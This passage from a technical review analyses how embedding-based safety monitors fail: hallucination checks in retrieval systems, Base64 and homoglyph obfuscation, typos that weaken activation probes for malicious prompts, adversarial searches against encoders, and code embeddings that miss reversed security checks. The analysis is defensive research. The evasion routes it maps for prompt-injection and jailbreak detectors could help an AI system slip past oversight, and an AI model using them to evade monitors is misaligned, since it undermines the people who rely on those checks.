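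Converting adjusted R² back to ordinary R² for 300 test answers gives very roughly 0.75 to 0.9 for the 4,096-dimension encoders and a value below zero for MiniLM. If that is right, the large encoders' embeddings do contain information about the size of a number, but cosine similarity reflects little of it, much as with sentiment.

### Fixing the catch rate and counting false alarms

Small factual errors also matter when a language model answers questions from documents that a search system has retrieved, a set-up called *retrieval-augmented generation*. A claim that the documents don't support is a *hallucination*. A common check embeds the answer and the documents, and flags the answer if it is far from all of them:

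score = 1 − max cos(answer, document).

In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) measured how many correct answers such a check flags when set to catch about 95 percent of the false ones. The main version of Sinha's monitor averages three scores: the embedding score, an NLI model's estimate of how poorly the documents support the answer, and the share of the answer's words with no similar word in the documents.

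Sinha set the threshold with *split conformal prediction*. The method scores n answers known to be false, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and uses the score at position ⌈(n + 1)α⌉ as the threshold, where α is the share of false answers the monitor may miss. With 19 false answers and α = 0.1, that is the second-lowest score. A new false answer of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it has a 2 in 20 chance of falling below the threshold and being missed. The monitor therefore catches 90 percent of false answers on average, whatever the distribution of the scores.

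The guarantee covers only false answers that resemble the calibration set, and it says nothing about correct answers. If correct answers score just as high as false ones, the monitor reaches its target by flagging nearly everything. The false positive rate therefore shows whether the score is any good. Sinha measured it on four datasets:

| Dataset | False answers caught | Correct answers flagged |
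|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, swapped answers | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| WikiBio | 96.5% | 50% |

For Natural Questions, Sinha created false answers by taking the answer to a different question on a similar topic. These scored 0.493 on average and correct answers scored 0.110, with no overlap between the two groups. On HaluEval, the averages were 0.332 for false answers and 0.302 for correct ones. Catching 95 percent of the false answers there required a threshold of 0.06, which also flagged every correct answer.

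All four results come from the combined score, although Sinha presents them as failures or successes of embeddings. The paper tests cosine distance by itself only on HaluEval, where the false positive rate was again 100 percent, both with BGE and with a larger encoder from OpenAI. The rates for RAGTruth and WikiBio are less certain. The RAGTruth rate is based on 65 correct answers and has a confidence interval of 77 to 95 percent. In WikiBio, 92 percent of the 238 texts contain errors, which leaves only about 19 correct ones.

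Accepting more misses hardly helped on HaluEval. When the monitor caught 80.6 percent of the false answers, it still flagged 90.2 percent of the correct ones. Flagging 80.6 percent of all answers at random would have done better, since it would catch about as many false answers and flag fewer correct ones.

### The comparison with an LLM judge

Sinha then tried other methods on HaluEval. One was an *LLM judge*, a language model that reads the document and the answer and replies with one word, "faithful" or "hallucination".

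| Method | False answers caught | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BGE embeddings | 94.3% | 100% |
| OpenAI embeddings | 94.9% | 100% |
| Cross-encoder | 94.9% | 99% |
| NLI ensemble | 93.2% | 57% |
| LLM judge | 67.0% | 7% |

The judge flagged far fewer correct answers, but it caught only 67 percent of the false ones. For a fairer comparison, Sinha estimated the embedding-based monitor's false positive rate at that same catch rate. The estimate was about 78 percent, still much higher than the judge's.

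These results don't show that the judge could replace a monitor that must catch 95 percent of errors. Sinha did not calibrate the judge, and its one-word verdicts have no threshold to lower, so its false positive rate at that level is unknown. The paper often calls the judge GPT-4, but the model was GPT-4o-mini, which is smaller and cheaper. An appendix also gives the judge's false positive rate as 11 percent instead of 7.

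Sinha concludes that all methods based on semantic similarity fail and that only reasoning succeeds. The NLI ensemble doesn't fit that description well. Its catch rate of 93 percent came with a false positive rate of 57 percent, which is too high for most uses but clearly better than chance. Because the ensemble and the judge ran at such different catch rates, the results don't show how large the judge's advantage over NLI is.

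### Errors made to order

ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's errors on request, although Sinha describes them as real hallucinations, in contrast to the swapped answers. In *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a question and the correct answer, and told it to write a plausible wrong one, such as "U.S. Highway 70" for "U.S. Highway 60". ChatGPT then picked the more convincing of two attempts. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) accordingly class HaluEval as synthetic and RAGTruth, whose errors arose while models were doing ordinary tasks, as natural.

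Errors written on request can differ from correct answers in ways that come from how they were made, such as length. *Chainpoll* (2023) reports that in HaluEval's question-answering part, false answers averaged 66 characters and correct ones 14. About 90 percent of the correct answers were shorter than 25 characters, compared with 5 percent of the false ones. Flagging every answer of 25 characters or more would therefore catch about 95 percent of the errors, with a false positive rate of about 10 percent. If Sinha's sample came from this part, counting characters would have beaten every calibrated method in the table above.

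The length difference may explain why embeddings did worse than chance. A one-word correct answer such as "Conservative" has little in common with a whole document, while a longer false answer can repeat many of its words. If so, the 100 percent figure reflects the length mismatch at least as much as the subtlety of the errors.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that wrong answers tend to be longer even when models answer questions normally, not just when the errors are made to order, and that simple length statistics often match or beat more sophisticated detectors.

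In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) controlled for length with 212 questions that a non-expert answered from memory. The wrong answers were about as long as the correct ones. Across four encoders, the correct answer was closer to the question 69 to 78 percent of the time. The rate was 88 percent in subjects such as science, where the errors used vocabulary from neighboring topics, but only 57 percent in subjects such as programming, where the wrong answer kept the form and terms of the correct one. All the errors came from one person, so the exact rates may not generalize.

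On HaluEval, the same encoders succeeded in 88 to 97 percent of cases, and in a separate test cosine similarity to the question reached an AUROC of 0.941. Sinha's results, which seem to conflict with these, came from comparing answers with documents. Marín's HaluEval data may also contain a pairing error. With mpnet, the correct and false answers to a question had an average similarity of just 0.10, about the same as Liu and Shu found for random Reddit comments. The similarity should be higher, because ChatGPT wrote the false answers to resemble the correct ones.

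*DetailVerifyBench* (2026) compares natural and artificial errors more directly, by testing whether models can locate false details in long image captions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.64 on errors that researchers had inserted and 0.10 on errors that captioning models had made, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.45 and 0.07. The models ranked in much the same order on both kinds. These models weren't embedding monitors, but the result suggests that artificial errors can be useful for choosing between monitors even when scores on them badly overstate how well any monitor will work.

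RAGTruth is therefore the best evidence on natural errors in Sinha's study, and the combined score did poorly on it. Sinha also predicts that embeddings will get worse at detecting errors as language models improve, because GPT-3's errors in WikiBio were easier to detect than ChatGPT's in HaluEval. But those datasets also differ in task and in how the errors arose. Within RAGTruth, the false positive rate was 86 percent for Llama 2 and 89 percent for OpenAI's models, too small a difference to suggest a trend. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the study is weak evidence about the errors of current models.

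Artificial errors can also spoil a monitor's calibration. Sinha's method set a threshold of 0.474 when calibrated on swapped answers, but HaluEval's false answers scored 0.332 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.14. If those scores are roughly normally distributed, a monitor that kept that threshold would catch only about 16 percent of HaluEval's errors, instead of the 95 percent it was calibrated to catch.

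## What do encodings, misspellings and deliberate perturbations do to an embedding?

A misspelling that wouldn't confuse any reader can move a text's embedding a long way, even though adding a zero to a dose barely moves it. Base64, an encoding that rewrites data using 64 plain characters, probably moves the embedding further, although anyone with a decoder can recover the text exactly. These large shifts can cause a monitor to raise false alarms or miss a known attack.

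### How familiar words become fragments

Most tokenizers learn their vocabulary from a large body of text. In *byte-pair encoding*, the usual method for chatbots, the tokenizer starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighboring pair into a new token. Common words end up as one token, while rare strings remain split into several.

The table shows roughly what happens to a harmless sentence. The exact splits vary by tokenizer, so these are only illustrations.

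| Form | Text | Possible tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The library opens at nine | The · library · opens · at · nine |
| One look-alike letter | The librаry opens at nine | The · lib · r · а · ry · opens · at · nine |
| Base64 | VGhlIGxpYnJhcnkgb3BlbnMgYXQgbmluZQ== | VG · hl · IG · xp · Yn · Jh · cn · kg · … |

In the second row, the "a" in "library" is Cyrillic. *Data interference* (2025) describes such look-alikes, or *homoglyphs*, as characters that people can hardly tell apart but that have different numbers in Unicode, the standard catalog of characters. The tokenizer works from those numbers, so it can't use its token for "library" and splits the word into smaller pieces instead.

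Base64 does more damage because it turns every three bytes into four characters, regardless of where words begin. The word "library" becomes "bGlicmFyeQ==" on its own, but in the sentence above, the word and the spaces around it become "IGxpYnJhcnkg". An encoder would have to learn three spellings of every word, one for each position in a three-byte group where the word can start.

The encoder then looks up a vector for each fragment. It learned those vectors from other contexts, so their average has little to do with libraries. Attention can partly rebuild a word from its pieces, as it does for rare words, but only if similar pieces appeared often enough in the training data.

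In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) damaged the sentences in STS-B and measured how much of nine sentence encoders' correlation with human similarity ratings survived. Deleting 10 percent of the words left 87 to 89 percent of the correlation, while replacing 10 percent of the characters at random left only 51 to 63 percent.

Character errors and word errors differ in severity, though. If each character has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, about 41 percent of five-letter words contain an error. Tao and colleagues found that replacing one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting one word changed 1.0 to 1.7. When the two kinds of edit changed the same number of tokens, the word edits moved the embedding about three times as far. Fragmentation therefore explains much of the effect, but losing content also moves the embedding.

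The best evidence for the role of tokenization comes from CANINE, a model that reads single characters and so has no words to break up. It kept 70 percent of its correlation under character noise, compared with 49 to 55 percent for three word-piece models given the same contrastive training and noise. *TokSuite* (2025) likewise found that tokenizers with whole-word tokens tend to be more vulnerable to noise. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), look-alike letters also made a RoBERTa classifier much worse at recognizing AI-written text, probably because they turned common tokens into rare ones.

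### Noticing that a text looks odd

To handle altered text, a monitor needs two separate abilities, detecting that the text looks unusual and identifying what it says. Detection is much easier because the fragments show that the text is encoded.

Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, built a filter that divides the number of characters in a prompt by the number of tokens and flags the prompt if the ratio falls below a threshold, which is 2.92 for GPT-4o's tokenizer. With that tokenizer, a 613-character English passage takes 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a cipher shifts each letter three places in the alphabet, the same passage takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token.

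The filter was tested on about 20,000 English prompts and five encoded versions of each, including Base64 and reversed text. Its overall accuracy was at least 99.7 percent with each of four tokenizers. It adds almost no computation, because the language model has to tokenize the prompt anyway.

A short encoded passage inside a long ordinary prompt hardly changes the average number of characters per token, so Zychlinski and Kainan also describe a version that checks a few tokens at a time. The filter needs another correction for ordinary Chinese and Arabic, which also have few characters per token. GPT-2's tokenizer often splits one Chinese character into several tokens, each of which decodes separately to at least one character. The decoded pieces therefore contain more characters in total than the original text, and the filter uses this difference to recognize non-Latin script.

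The filter detects only encoding, so a birthday invitation in Base64 would score about the same as an attack in Base64. Its near-perfect accuracy also comes from comparing encoded text with ordinary English prompts. Zychlinski and Kainan did not report how often the filter wrongly flags log files, configuration files or long identifiers, which people often paste into coding assistants. Look-alike letters were not among the five encodings, and a single one in a long prompt would barely change the ratio.

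### Knowing what it says

A model that fails to understand an encoded request can look as if it is behaving safely. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, Maddula (2026) tried to separate the two. The study rewrote 300 harmful requests in six altered forms each and gave the originals and the rewrites to five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. An LLM judge classified most of the 10,500 responses. The table shows five of the seven forms and leaves out the few unclassifiable responses.

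| Form of the request | Harmful help | Safe response | Failure to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 22.9% | 76.9% | 0.3% |
| Invisible characters | 17.2% | 82.1% | 0.7% |
| Look-alike letters | 16.9% | 76.3% | 6.3% |
| Digits in place of letters | 2.4% | 60.4% | 36.5% |
| Base64 | 0.1% | 32.9% | 65.6% |

The models gave almost no harmful help when requests were encoded in Base64, mostly because they failed to understand them. Of the 343 requests that had drawn harmful help in plain text, 299 led to a failure to understand and only 34 to a safe response. Mistral 7B's response to one request began with a statement that it had decoded the request, followed by a recipe for tomato sauce. A test that measured only harmful help would make the models look safer with encoding, but a more capable model that can decode Base64 wouldn't have this accidental protection.

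Look-alike letters are harder for a monitor to handle because they break up the tokens that a small encoder relies on, while the models usually still understood the request.

The exact percentages need some caution. Mistral 7B alone produced 85 percent of the harmful responses. Some of the altered forms also added emojis or a question frame, so the differences are not due to the characters alone. Maddula included no benign requests. A human annotator also found fewer failures to understand than the LLM judge did.

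### A classifier that learned the format

*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) shows how a classifier can appear to learn what encoded text says when it has only learned to detect the encoding. Akhi fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, a language model of the BERT family, on about 4,200 synthetic prompts labeled benign or malicious. The training set contained no *obfuscated* attacks (those encoded or otherwise disguised) and none that split an instruction into parts.

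When the test attacks were of kinds included in the training set, the classifier made no errors. When most were of kinds missing from it, accuracy was 75.5 percent. Akhi then added 24 malicious examples to the training set, 15 of them obfuscated and 9 split. Accuracy rose from 66.7 to 96.5 percent on a test set of 418 benign prompts and other attacks of these two kinds. Making the training set or the model larger had no comparable effect.

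But none of those benign prompts was obfuscated or split, so a classifier could do well by flagging everything in an unusual format. Akhi therefore wrote 200 more prompts with new structures, half of them harmless. The table shows the results for the obfuscated ones, averaged over three training runs, with 50 prompts of each type. The last row is the mean of the two rows above it.

| Obfuscated prompts | Before the 24 examples | After |
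|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly flagged | 23.3% | 96.0% |
| Benign, correctly passed | 92.0% | 9.3% |
| Balanced accuracy | 57.7% | 52.7% |

After the change, the classifier was no better at telling harmful from harmless obfuscated prompts, and if anything slightly worse. Before, it flagged malicious prompts 2.9 times as often as benign ones, so an alarm was some evidence of an attack. Afterwards the ratio was 1.06, so an alarm indicated little more than that the prompt was obfuscated.

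The three published detectors that Akhi tested also flagged most of the benign obfuscated prompts, between 88 and 100 percent of them. One of the three, ProtectAI v2, had the best accuracy on Akhi's main test, at 93.6 percent. A test needs benign and malicious examples in every format, or a detector will score better by reacting to the format.

Akhi attributes the false alarms to the lack of benign obfuscated prompts in the training data and plans to add some. This should reduce the false alarms, but it cannot teach the classifier to decode. If the classifier can't decode part of a prompt, it can only go by the surrounding words or guess.

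Blocking all encoded text may still be sensible for a shop's customer service bot, whose users have little reason to write in Base64, but it would be a poor policy for a programming assistant.

### Decoding before monitoring

If an encoder can't read Base64, a program can decode the text before the encoder processes it. This works for standard encodings, but the program has to recognize them, and ordinary text can look encoded. For example, the word "nine" is valid Base64 and decodes to three meaningless bytes, so the program has to check whether its output is readable. It also has to handle every encoding the monitored language model can read, including ciphers that a user explains in the prompt.

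Handling look-alike letters requires *normalization*, which replaces variant characters with a standard form. Unicode defines two kinds of equivalence. *Canonical* equivalence covers different ways of storing the same character, such as "é" as one character or as "e" plus an accent. *Compatibility* equivalence is looser and treats "²" as a variant of "2". NFKC, a common normalization procedure, applies both.

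NFKC doesn't turn a Cyrillic "а" into a Latin "a", because they belong to different alphabets. In *confusable detection without nfkc*, the developer paultendo reports that NFKC leaves about 613 characters that resemble Latin letters unchanged.

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) specifies ways to detect such problems, and its table links about 6,565 characters to their look-alikes. In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, paultendo points out that the table is meant for detection, not for rewriting text, and that it conflicts with NFKC in 31 cases. For example, the table maps the old long s, "ſ", to "f" because they look alike, but NFKC turns it into "s". Replacing every look-alike would also garble ordinary Russian, because some Cyrillic letters look like Latin ones.

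Normalization can introduce errors that a monitor should catch. For example, NFKC turns a dose of "10² units" into "102 units". Tao and colleagues recommend spelling correction for embedding-based search, and it would probably help many monitors too. But a corrector that turns "Crance" into "France" might also replace an unfamiliar drug name with a familiar one. A monitor that receives only the cleaned-up text can't detect these changes.

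### Misspellings and activation probes

Reading a large language model's internal state doesn't automatically make a monitor robust to misspellings, even though the model itself can understand many of them. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) reported this in *Latent Undertow*. They work at Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. They trained an activation probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal vectors, to detect malicious prompts in Llama-3.1-8B. The probe reads a single vector, at the marker that ends the user's message.

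At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the probe caught 97.4 percent of malicious prompts. After an average of 3.3 small edits per message, such as typing a neighboring key's letter or omitting a period, it caught 85.4 percent. The model handled such errors well. When asked for the capital of "Crance", it interpreted the word as France and answered Paris.

AUROC hardly changed, falling from 0.998 to 0.993, because the probe still ranked most malicious prompts above most benign ones. But typos pushed many malicious prompts below the strict threshold, which an operator who looked only at AUROC would have missed.

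A typo rotates the model's internal vector at the misspelled word by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but less than 15 percent of this effect remains ten tokens later. In its blog post *Your Model Reads Through Typos. Your Probe Doesn't*, Zenity Labs compares this rotation with the 34.6 degrees between two unrelated prompts and concludes that a typo changes the representation more than a different prompt does.

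This comparison is misleading because the 34.6 degrees appear to come from the end-of-message marker, which is the same token in both prompts, while the typo figure comes from the token that the typo changed. A typo ten tokens before the end-of-message marker rotated the marker's vector by only 4.7 degrees.

The effect is local, so detection depends on which tokens the probe reads. The table shows the percentage-point change in the detection rate for typos near the end of the message and for typos in every second word.

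| What the probe reads | Typos near the end | Typos in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| End-of-message marker only | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Average over all tokens, after a small network | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Attention-weighted average over all tokens | −0.5 | −3.8 |

An average over many tokens hides a few typos for the same reason it hides a changed dose in a long text. When typos occur throughout the text, too few intact tokens remain to outweigh the damaged ones. A weighted average does better because it can give damaged tokens less weight.

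David and colleagues got the best result by changing where the probe is applied. They add a fixed 30-token text after the user's message, apply the probe at the end of that text, and then return the model to its earlier state so the added text doesn't affect the answer. With a probe retrained for this position, the typos near the end caused a loss of only 0.6 points. Training the original probe on misspelled prompts still left a loss of 3.7 points.

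Unfamiliar data hurt the probe much more than typos did. On datasets it wasn't trained on, the original probe caught only 38.9 percent of malicious prompts without typos, at a false positive rate of 1 percent. The added text raised this to 47.2 percent.

### Training encoders against perturbations

Deliberate perturbations are harder to resist than random typos, because an attacker can try many changes and keep the ones that work. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tests whether training against one kind of change also protects against others. One of the tested models is a search encoder that uses mean pooling and cosine similarity, so it makes the same comparison as an embedding-distance monitor.

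For the edits, an automated search repeatedly changed an irrelevant passage until the encoder ranked it first for a query, trying 256 candidates at each of up to 512 steps. For the insertions, Tamber and colleagues added an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage and counted any rise in similarity as a success. The table shows the average number of steps the search needed and the success rate of the insertions.

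| Encoder's extra training | Simple edits to characters and words | Token swaps guided by the encoder | Unrelated sentence inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 steps | 16 steps | 31.2% |
| Simple edits | 161 steps | 20 steps | 29.5% |
| Guided token swaps | 66 steps | 18 steps | 30.2% |
| Inserted text | 64 steps | 16 steps | 10.2% |
| Paraphrases | 62 steps | 16 steps | 29.6% |
| Combined | 163 steps | 24 steps | 10.4% |

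Training against edits hardly helped with inserted text, and training against inserted text did nothing for edits. The combined training, which also included small shifts to the token vectors but no paraphrases, gave the best overall protection. Search quality rose slightly, from 57.0 to 57.7.

No form of training stopped the edits for long. Even after the combined training, the search for simple edits succeeded in 93.5 percent of cases and the guided swaps always succeeded. An operator can limit how often someone queries a monitor, but many encoders are public, so an attacker can run the search on their own copy.

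These attacks all try to *raise* similarity, as would someone who wants a bad rewrite to be judged close to an approved text. Getting past a store of forbidden prompts requires lowering similarity, which Tamber and colleagues did not test.

Two other studies trained models to keep the embedding unchanged when characters change. Tao and colleagues replaced half of the matching pairs in contrastive training with pairs made of a clean sentence and a noisy copy of it. A BERT encoder trained this way kept 59 percent of its correlation with human ratings when 10 percent of characters were altered, up from 52 percent.

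Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, worked on CLIP's text encoder. For a caption S, they search for a one-character change S′ that moves the embedding as far as possible. They then adjust the new encoder f to reduce

‖f₀(S) − f(S′)‖²,

where f₀ is the original encoder. The altered caption's embedding therefore moves toward the embedding that the original caption used to have. When an attacker could change one character of a news text, accuracy at identifying its topic rose from 44.5 to 63.3 percent.

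*Denoising* methods clean up an encoder's output without changing the encoder. In *CDAE*, Heydari, Abbasi and colleagues (2026) trained a small network that compresses a BERT embedding from 768 numbers to 128. During training, they altered 70 percent of a sentence's content words by deleting them, masking them or replacing them with synonyms. They trained the network to reconstruct the original sentence's embedding from the altered sentence's embedding, and used a contrastive loss to pull the compressed versions of the two embeddings together.

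The compressed embeddings were more stable. With 90 percent of the content words deleted, they identified the original among 3,000 sentences 47 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for the next best method. This result is better evidence than their higher cosine similarities, because a network that gave every sentence the same vector would have perfect cosine similarity but could not tell sentences apart.

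This steadiness is a risk for a safety monitor, though. A sentence that has lost most of its content words no longer gives the same instruction, and a monitor should detect a deleted constraint. The content words also include adverbs, and standard taggers class "not" as an adverb, so the training may have made the network insensitive to a missing "not". Heydari and colleagues acknowledge that strong perturbations can change a sentence's meaning, but they did not test perturbations that reverse it.

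### One letter apart

Changing one letter in "Do not delete the backups" can introduce a typo ("Do not delete the backupd") or reverse the instruction ("Do now delete the backups"). If an encoder guarantees a similarity of at least 0.95 after any one-letter change, both altered sentences must score at least 0.95 against the original, and a monitor with a lower threshold would pass both.

An encoder needs to treat "backupd" as a misspelling but "now" as a different word, so the number of changed letters is the wrong measure of how much variation it should ignore.

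Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran into this problem in training. When they allowed any one-character change, CLIP's accuracy at recognizing ordinary images fell from 74.7 to 65.5 percent. Most of the loss disappeared when they excluded changes that create a new English word. That rule would exclude "now", but it would probably allow "50 mg" in place of "5 mg", because "50" is not an English word. An encoder for safety monitoring would need a stricter rule that also protects numbers, units and names.

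*SAGE* (Goel, Lee and Ramchandran, 2025) tests whether an embedding model can both tolerate surface noise and detect changes in meaning. The model should rate a document with surface noise, such as missing characters, as closest to the original, a summary as less close, and a document with changed meaning as least close. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best of five commercial encoders scored 0.319 and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small scored 0.011. Levenshtein ratio, which only counts character edits, scored 0.333.

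These scores are hard to interpret because the main text and the appendix describe the test differently. The main text gives negation and factual changes as examples of changed meaning, but the appendix lists only shuffled sentences and shuffled words. The appendix also describes the score as an average over three conditions, while the main text counts only documents that meet all three. Many scores are close to one third, the score a model would get under the averaging rule if it always met one condition and never the other two.

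A more direct test would compare an encoder's embeddings of an original instruction, a misspelled copy, and a copy whose meaning is reversed by changing the same number of letters. Neither Tamber and colleagues nor Heydari and colleagues report such a test, so some of the robustness they measured may come from encoders being less sensitive to small changes of every kind.

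## Does it treat code and prose alike?

When a coding assistant turns an instruction into a program, a monitor may have to compare code with prose or one version of a program with another, and both comparisons can go wrong. A program and the description it follows exactly may have distant embeddings because they share so few words. Two programs may have nearly identical embeddings even though one security check differs between them.

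This short Python function lets users delete only their own records:

```
def can_delete(user, record):
    return user.id == record.owner_id
```

Replacing `==` (equal) with `!=` (not equal) reverses the check, so owners can't delete their own records and everyone else can. Since no word changes, the lexical overlap of the two versions is 1. The next version behaves just like the original, but its overlap with it is only 4/13, or about 0.31:

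```
def may_remove(person, item):
    if item.owner_id == person.id:
        return True
    return False
```

### Flawed functions and their patches

In *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code*, Farhad and Dass (2026) measured how far real security patches move an embedding. They took 3,789 pairs of C and C++ functions, each with a flawed version and a patched one, from PrimeVul, a collection of known vulnerabilities. They embedded both versions with five language models for code, averaging the token vectors.

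| Model | Mean cosine | Median cosine |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.9988 | 0.9998 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.9970 | 0.9995 |
| CodeT5-770M | 0.9867 | 0.9979 |
| CodeT5-base | 0.9834 | 0.9978 |
| UniXcoder | 0.9767 | 0.9929 |

Patches often change only a line or two, and a small edit shifts the embedding less in longer code, so high similarities are no surprise. But Farhad and Dass don't report the similarity of unrelated functions, and CodeBERT may place nearly all code close together. *Functional Consistency of LLM Code Embeddings* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used CodeBERT's cosine similarity to find pairs of functions that do the same thing. At a threshold of 0.5, it accepted 98 percent of the true matches, but only 13 percent of the pairs it accepted were true matches. Accepting every pair would have done about as well. CodeBERT's similarity of 0.9988 may therefore be due more to how it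 embeds code in general than to how little the patches change.

Farhad and Dass also compared the functions' *abstract syntax trees*, which represent a program's grammatical structure. In the tree for `can_delete`, for example, the return statement contains a comparison, which contains the two values being compared. They counted how many nodes they had to insert, delete or replace to turn one tree into the other.

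In one example, a patch changed a version check from "at least" to "equal to" and read the version from a field instead of calling a function. The cosine similarity between the two versions was 0.96. Comparing the whole trees, which had 74 and 75 nodes, gave a structural similarity of 0.20, because the method replaced large unchanged parts along with the changed ones. Comparing only the region around the change gave 0.91.

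This localized comparison adds information because structural similarity overlaps only partly with embedding similarity. Farhad and Dass divided about 1,088 of the smaller pairs at the median of each measure. Embedding similarity was above its median and structural similarity below in 20.5 percent of the pairs, and the reverse was true in 20.6 percent. If the measures were unrelated, each of these groups would contain 25 percent. The tree also shows where a change occurred, but not whether it is safe, since reversing the check in `can_delete` alters only one node.

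They suggest treating a patched function's high similarity to the flawed version as a sign that some risk remains. At least one of three automatic code checkers flagged 61 percent of the patched functions that scored highest on their combined measure. Some of these warnings concern minor matters, such as storing a value that the program never uses, and others may be false alarms. A correct patch may also need only one line, which would leave the function very similar to the flawed version. The score might help a team decide which patches to review first, but it is poor evidence that any particular patch failed.

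*VulCoCo* (2025), a method for finding copies of known vulnerable code, makes better use of the same distances. It first retrieves functions that are similar to a known flawed function, then discards any that are closer to the patched version than to the flawed one. For embeddings of length 1, with t for the function under test, v for the flawed version and f for the fixed one, a function stays on the list if

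t · v > t · f, or equivalently t · (v − f) > 0.

The subtraction removes everything the flawed and fixed versions share, which accounts for most of an ordinary cosine. But the remaining difference is small. If v and f have a cosine of 0.99, they are only about 0.14 apart, so unrelated differences in the function under test can easily change the result. The method also requires a known flaw and its patch for comparison.

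### Rewrites that change nothing

A monitor also has to tolerate rewrites that don't change a program's behavior. In *Lost in the Latent Space*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 embedding models on such rewrites. They had a language model rewrite 300 short programs, 100 each in C++, Java and Python, in five ways and at three strengths. They kept only rewrites that passed 100 tests of the program's behavior, which gave 4,500 pairs of original and rewritten programs.

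The table shows the average cosine distance from the original for four of the models. In each cell, the lower number is for the lightest rewrites and the higher one for the heaviest.

| Rewrite | Voyage-Code-3 | Qwen3-8B | CodeR | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loops and branches | 0.006–0.029 | 0.010–0.037 | 0.015–0.073 | 0.035–0.167 |
| Data and declarations | 0.006–0.038 | 0.011–0.044 | 0.017–0.102 | 0.039–0.243 |
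| Names, layout, comments | 0.016–0.051 | 0.028–0.076 | 0.033–0.122 | 0.066–0.288 |
| Division into functions | 0.010–0.054 | 0.017–0.064 | 0.042–0.154 | 0.069–0.371 |
| Added code with no effect | 0.017–0.089 | 0.024–0.087 | 0.041–0.221 | 0.095–0.453 |

Both studies tested UniXcoder, so their results can be compared. Real security patches moved its embedding by 0.023 on average, while even the lightest rewrites of loops and branches, which don't change what the program does, moved it by 0.035. A threshold low enough to catch the typical security patch would also flag most harmless rewrites. The comparison is imperfect because Sun and colleagues used short, self-contained functions, in which any edit affects a larger share of the text.

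Rewriting loops and branches shifted the embedding least in all 14 models. This matters for security because access checks are usually comparisons and branches. But Sun and colleagues tested only rewrites that preserve behavior, so they didn't measure whether reversing a branch would shift the embedding more.

They conclude that models that are better at finding code with the same function move less under these rewrites. That holds for the group averages but not for every model. Heavy rewrites of loops and branches moved E5-Base by only 0.031, less than half as far as CodeR, although E5-Base was among the worst at finding equivalent programs and CodeR was the best. As with sentiment, the size of a shift is hard to interpret unless we know how far apart the model places unrelated texts.

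In *CreativeBench*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use CodeXEmbed, an embedding model for code, to measure how original a program is, so they checked that trivial edits don't count as originality. Renaming one variable moved the embedding by 0.0008. Solutions to the same problem by different language models were 0.0813 apart on average, about a hundred times as far.

This insensitivity to renaming variables is desirable, because a variable's name normally has no effect on what a program does. The same check also showed some unwanted sensitivity. Adding comments until a program grew from 184 to 801 characters moved the embedding by 0.0333, about 41 percent of the average distance between different models' solutions. Even changing the embedding software's length setting moved it by 0.0040, five times as far as the renaming did. Wang and colleagues didn't test a one-symbol edit that reverses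 a program's behavior.

### Function or style

Sun and colleagues also tested what makes programs close together. In one test, they took a solution to a programming problem and searched for solutions to the same problem in other programming languages. In another, they searched for different programs by the same author. A search succeeded if at least one of the ten nearest programs was a match.

CodeR found the same problem 99.6 percent of the time and the same author 48.1 percent of the time. Llama-Embed-8B found the same problem 14.2 percent of the time and the same author 97.3 percent of the time. Across the 14 models, the two success rates correlated at −0.932. A monitor that uses a model like Llama-Embed-8B to compare code with approved examples may partly be measuring who wrote the code, and may flag a new colleague's safe program.

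The trade-off was much weaker when the researchers trained small networks to read the same kinds of information from the embeddings. The networks predicted the type of algorithm (such as "greedy" or "dynamic programming") and the author, and the correlation between the two scores was −0.473. This could well be chance, since there were only 14 models, several from the same families. Here too, the embeddings contain information that the distances between them don't reflect.

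Li and colleagues built a harder test of function. They started from student solutions to 104 programming tasks and had language models write four kinds of variant, covering every combination of same or different behavior with similar or different code. They then ran the variants on a test case for each task to determine whether their behavior had changed.

They then tested whether BGE-M3, a general-purpose encoder, would classify each variant as equivalent to its original at a similarity threshold of 0.6. The table gives the percentage it classified correctly before training, after training on the original solutions, and after training on the new variants.

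| Variant | No extra training | Original solutions | New variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same behavior, similar code | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Same behavior, different code | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Different behavior, different code | 3.8% | 29.6% | 84.5% |
| Different behavior, similar code | 0.2% | 14.9% | 74.3% |

The paper calls these F1 scores, but they match the percentage of correct answers. The 0.2 percent, for example, matches 2 correct out of 813. Without extra training, the encoder classified almost everything as equivalent, including programs that neither looked nor behaved like the original. This happened mainly because the threshold Li and colleagues had carried over from another dataset was too low for this encoder.

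After training, the encoder rejected most look-alikes without rejecting any equivalent program. Training on ordinary solutions helped much less, which again suggests that the choice of training pairs matters a great deal. However, the test variants came from the same 104 tasks and generation process as the training variants, so a model trained this way might do considerably worse on code from a real project. Its 26 percent error rate on look-alikes is already high for a security check.

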